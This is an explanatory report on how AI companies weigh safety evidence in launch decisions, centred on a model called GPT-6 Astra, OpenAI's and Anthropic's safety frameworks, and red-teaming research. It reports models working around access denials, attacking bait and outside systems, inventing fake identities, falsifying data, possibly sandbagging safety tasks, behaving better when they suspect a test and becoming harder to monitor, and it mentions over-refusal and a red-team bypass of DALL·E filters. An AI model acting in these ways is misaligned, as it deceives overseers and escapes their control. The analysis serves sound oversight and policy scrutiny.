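OpenAI mainly defended the launch by arguing that a well-behaved model needs less monitoring. It considers the main defence to be the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers and users intend, and monitoring an extra layer of protection. Its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, called Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

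The system card contains a lot of evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around another model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a system planted as bait during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
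| Caused an unintended result in office tasks, with users' default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur far less often than once in 1,000 comparisons. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is a low standard to beat, because it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

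Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate that attack, was not encouraged by scores that fell from high rates to about zero. Transformer quotes him as saying this looked like "whack-a-mole", in which a company suppresses specific bad behaviours without changing the motives behind them. OpenAI replied that it built several of the tests after Astra had finished training and did not train the model on copies of the bait test. But it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, so the model may have learned better judgement in general, or only how to behave in situations resembling those tasks.

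AISI's results give Greenblatt's doubt some support. The institute simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

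Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but users often don't give them. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to. The 12% figure from the hacking simulation shows that a score of zero on OpenAI's bait test was a poor guide to how Astra would respond to a similar temptation. It doesn't refute OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the system card gives no result for Sol on that simulation.

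Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Apollo had only three days for the work, which suggests that outside testers were still short of time two years after GPT-4o.

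OpenAI has a partial answer to this objection. When it removed the simulated coding cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But this filter can't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, a limitation that matters more for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but gives little reason for confidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Two OpenAI employees, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly said they were worried. Korbak called monitoring a model's reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". Williams feared that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. Transformer called the launch irresponsible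 but credited OpenAI with publishing so many unflattering results.

### What could have stopped each launch

| Warning | Did OpenAI measure it? | Was there a rule that could block the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's tests were rushed | The complaint was about time, not a result | An alarming result would have triggered the fallback plan |
| The April 2025 update felt off | No | No |
| Astra could hack well-protected systems | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
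| Astra was harder to monitor | Yes | No published limit |

OpenAI studied the decline in monitoring in far more detail than it had studied the oddness of the 2025 update, but it launched both times. The hacking result made more difference because OpenAI had decided in advance what a Critical rating would require.

OpenAI has promised something similar for monitoring. At the launch event, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would not accept a decline "beyond a certain level" and would stop scaling up its models until it regained enough confidence. Transformer asked what that level could be if Astra had not reached it. Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has passed that level or whether OpenAI has changed it.

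The power to decide was similar in these cases. For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. In 2024, the group also only advised them. OpenAI's leaders can say no, as they did to GPT-6.1 Astra, but none of these warnings gave anyone outside the company a veto. Even a review shared between two companies can fail if one of them skips it, as Microsoft did with Bing's trial in India.

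Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants AI companies to agree on common limits for monitoring to help avoid "races to the bottom", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Without such an agreement, a company that holds back a model it can't monitor well may lose customers to a rival that releases one.

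## How have companies justified these decisions, and do the reasons stand up?

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for less careful competitors in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how test results affect training and release. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

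For less extreme dangers, companies have mostly argued that they should start with strict limits and loosen them with experience, restrict only what adds to existing dangers, or leave users to decide what to create. Each argument justifies some of their decisions. But companies often loosened limits without publishing evidence that this was safe, and the frameworks leave the hardest judgements to the companies.

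### Starting strict and loosening later

A company can relax a tight limit once it has seen how people use a product, but it can't undo the harm a loose one has caused. Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify its broad ban on political uses, which it adopted because it did not yet know the risks.

A company's argument for a limit is strongest when it fixes the fault while the limit is in place and publishes tests of the fix, as Anthropic did with its browser agent. Microsoft published no such tests when it raised Bing's turn limits.

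A trouble-free pilot is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people try a restricted feature and none comes to harm. By the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of users, the true rate of harm could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. The early users may also be unusually careful, and criminals have little reason to attack a product that hardly anyone has.

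A strict limit can keep a company from learning whether it needs the limit. While ChatGPT refused to draw politicians, OpenAI could count the rejected requests, but it couldn't see what people would have done with the pictures. Giving the full product to a small group avoids this problem. Neither approach works for a model with downloadable weights, because the company can't tighten the limit again after release.

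### Restricting only what adds danger

If people can already cause a harm with other tools, restricting an AI model to prevent it may inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this reasoning to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

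Copied voices and hijacked email accounts usually fall far below that bar, so OpenAI deals with them through other rules and safeguards. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. Less than two weeks after revising the framework, which did not track flattery, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

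How much danger a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. When OpenAI rates how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, it captures gradual increases that a comparison with the latest rival models can miss. Suppose every new model lets 10% more people carry out an attack than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after eight releases the number of capable attackers has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

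OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause lets it lower its own requirements in response to a rival's model. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

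These are useful conditions, but the last one means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI would then have to judge for itself that the overall risk had barely grown, at a time when it had a commercial reason to think so.

### Leaving the choice to users

Jang defended letting ChatGPT make pictures of public figures partly by arguing that a company's staff are poor judges of what people should create. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of red-teaming research, gives this view some support. It calls a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what is harmful, as they do about hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that the output is never acceptable, as with leaked private information.

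Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with "dissentive" risks, meaning outputs that might be acceptable in some contexts, and 19 only with "consentive" risks, meaning outputs that are unacceptable in any context. They concluded that researchers were putting too much effort into preventing the first kind. They cite an earlier finding that training a model to avoid such outputs can make it refuse to help someone buy a can of Coke.

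Context can also matter for consentive risks, which Feffer and colleagues consider never acceptable. They include phishing messages in this group, but a company may want one to train its own staff. By 2026, OpenAI's models were writing working cyberattacks for vetted defenders.

The argument for letting users choose is weaker when somebody else bears the harm. It applies better to a user who asks for a violent story to read than to one who animates a former partner's photograph without her consent. OpenAI accepted this when it required living people's consent in Sora. Users can also be poor judges of their own interests, as when people in OpenAI's trial liked the model that flattered them.

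### OpenAI's thresholds

By fixing thresholds in advance, a company can decide what is too dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date. OpenAI's framework works as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests of a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, High or Critical. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for deeper tests, including expert red teaming.
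3. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model also needs them during development.
4. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a committee of the board.

Fortune reported that before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the revised framework, OpenAI rates a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. This makes sense, because a dangerous ability is less of a threat if criminals can't use it, but the decision to release a model then depends mostly on whether the safeguards are good enough.

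*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figures, so the company can choose its target after it knows what the model can do and when it wants to launch.

The gap was widest for the most dangerous models. In 2025, OpenAI had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level and promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until it had written one. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. When GPT-6 Astra did so in 2026, OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were sufficient.

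### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

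The policy did affect products. In a post explaining a later revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that to comply, it developed better classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated these safeguards in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with two lists. One is of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and the other is of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

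Anthropic had also found the thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. These problems are a good reason to doubt that a threshold alone can determine whether a model should be released, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because a company can treat an unclear result as a sign of danger, as Anthropic says it had done.

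Anthropic's best argument is that no company can build some safeguards alone. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for a model's weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise in name only by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it rightly rejected that option.

Its firm commitments to delay now depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

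| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor is careless | No firm commitment to delay |

(The policy does not list the last situation, so neither commitment to delay covers it.)

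Having a close and careless competitor is probably the most likely of these situations. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic (2026) says in its revision log that an April update to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. The version in force since July adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic paused general releases in November, which shows that it was willing to, but nobody could have predicted that pause from the policy.

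Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything, which goes too far because the earlier policy produced real safeguards. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest.

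In return, Anthropic offered more disclosure, and it now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review. Reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly, but the policy gives them no power to block a release.

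### Can red teaming stop a launch?

Feffer and colleagues doubted that red teaming had much influence on whether companies released a model. They studied six exercises found through public reports and news stories: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic or risky behaviour, but none led a company to withhold the model.

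They also found no standard for disclosure. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and a full set of attacks (38,961) in only one. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether fixes had worked because the organisers said too little about them.

The effort varied just as widely. Two of the exercises lasted six to seven months, while crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers short of time tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, so more complex attacks could go untested.

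Feffer and colleagues thought internal teams might never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with their interests. External testers may be more willing to recommend it but often have no power to enforce it. The researchers suggested that a mixed team could help if the company also had to disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

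Feffer and colleagues' six cases are weak evidence of how rarely testing stops a launch. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, the true share of exercises that stop one could be as high as 39%. Companies are also more likely to publicise tests of products they release, so a search of public reports would tend to miss products they cancelled because of testing. The researchers acknowledged that they could judge only what companies had disclosed.

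Ahmad and colleagues present OpenAI's view that red teaming is one part of a broader range of evaluations. They consider it most useful when a system is too new for reliable benchmarks. It can also improve a product without preventing its release. Red teamers found, for example, that "visual synonyms" could get sexual images past DALL·E's defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Feffer and colleagues partly agree, since red teaming in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

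This is a good reply to anyone who judges red teaming only by the launches it stops, but it also makes companies harder to hold to account. If every test is only one input among several, a company can always say the others outweighed it.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause on general releases show that a company's own tests can block a launch. The earlier finding that tests never stop a release therefore no longer holds, though outside testers still cannot veto one.

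Disclosure has improved unevenly. System cards now often give failure rates, and sometimes the number of tests behind them. But OpenAI did not publish the scores that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Law, reputation and computing costs

Companies can have other reasons for a restriction that they describe as a safety measure. These reasons would tend to leave different traces:

| Motive | What one would expect | A case that fits |
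|---|---|---|
| Safety | The limit matches a finding and loosens after better test results | Claude for Chrome |
| Law | The limit follows legal rules, or makes users responsible while the product stays the same | OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice |
| Reputation | The company acts after public complaints about a visible harm | Sora's videos of Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Computing cost | The limit applies to harmless and harmful uses alike | Bing's daily turn limit |

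None of these signs is conclusive, because motives overlap. A company that stops its model from recognising faces may be both obeying a privacy law and making the product safer. OpenAI blocked videos of King after his family objected, but the videos were also degrading.

How much a decision costs the company is a better guide to whether its stated reason is sincere. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company that gives up sales to fix a fault nobody outside has noticed is probably worried about the fault. But outsiders are unlikely to hear about such cases unless the company discloses them, and disclosing them also helps its reputation.

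Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 shows that the harm a delay does to a company can be hard to judge. Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier and was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for the sake of its image.

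### What California and the EU require companies to disclose

Anthropic says that governments, including California and the EU, have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document, partly because laws such as California's may define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds.

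On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers model reporting, input from external experts, responsibility for managing risk, and external reporting of critical safety incidents. It also has a heading on harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI presumably returned to the subject because of the legal requirements.

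Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own rules. But a framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, so outsiders may still not learn which finding led to a particular restriction or why the company never released a model. Duties concerning catastrophic risk are also a poor fit for decisions about singing, celebrity faces or chat length.

Amodei wants the law to do more than require disclosure. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. He also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Depending on who enforced it, such a law could give outsiders the power to stop a launch, which Feffer and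 colleagues found they often lacked.
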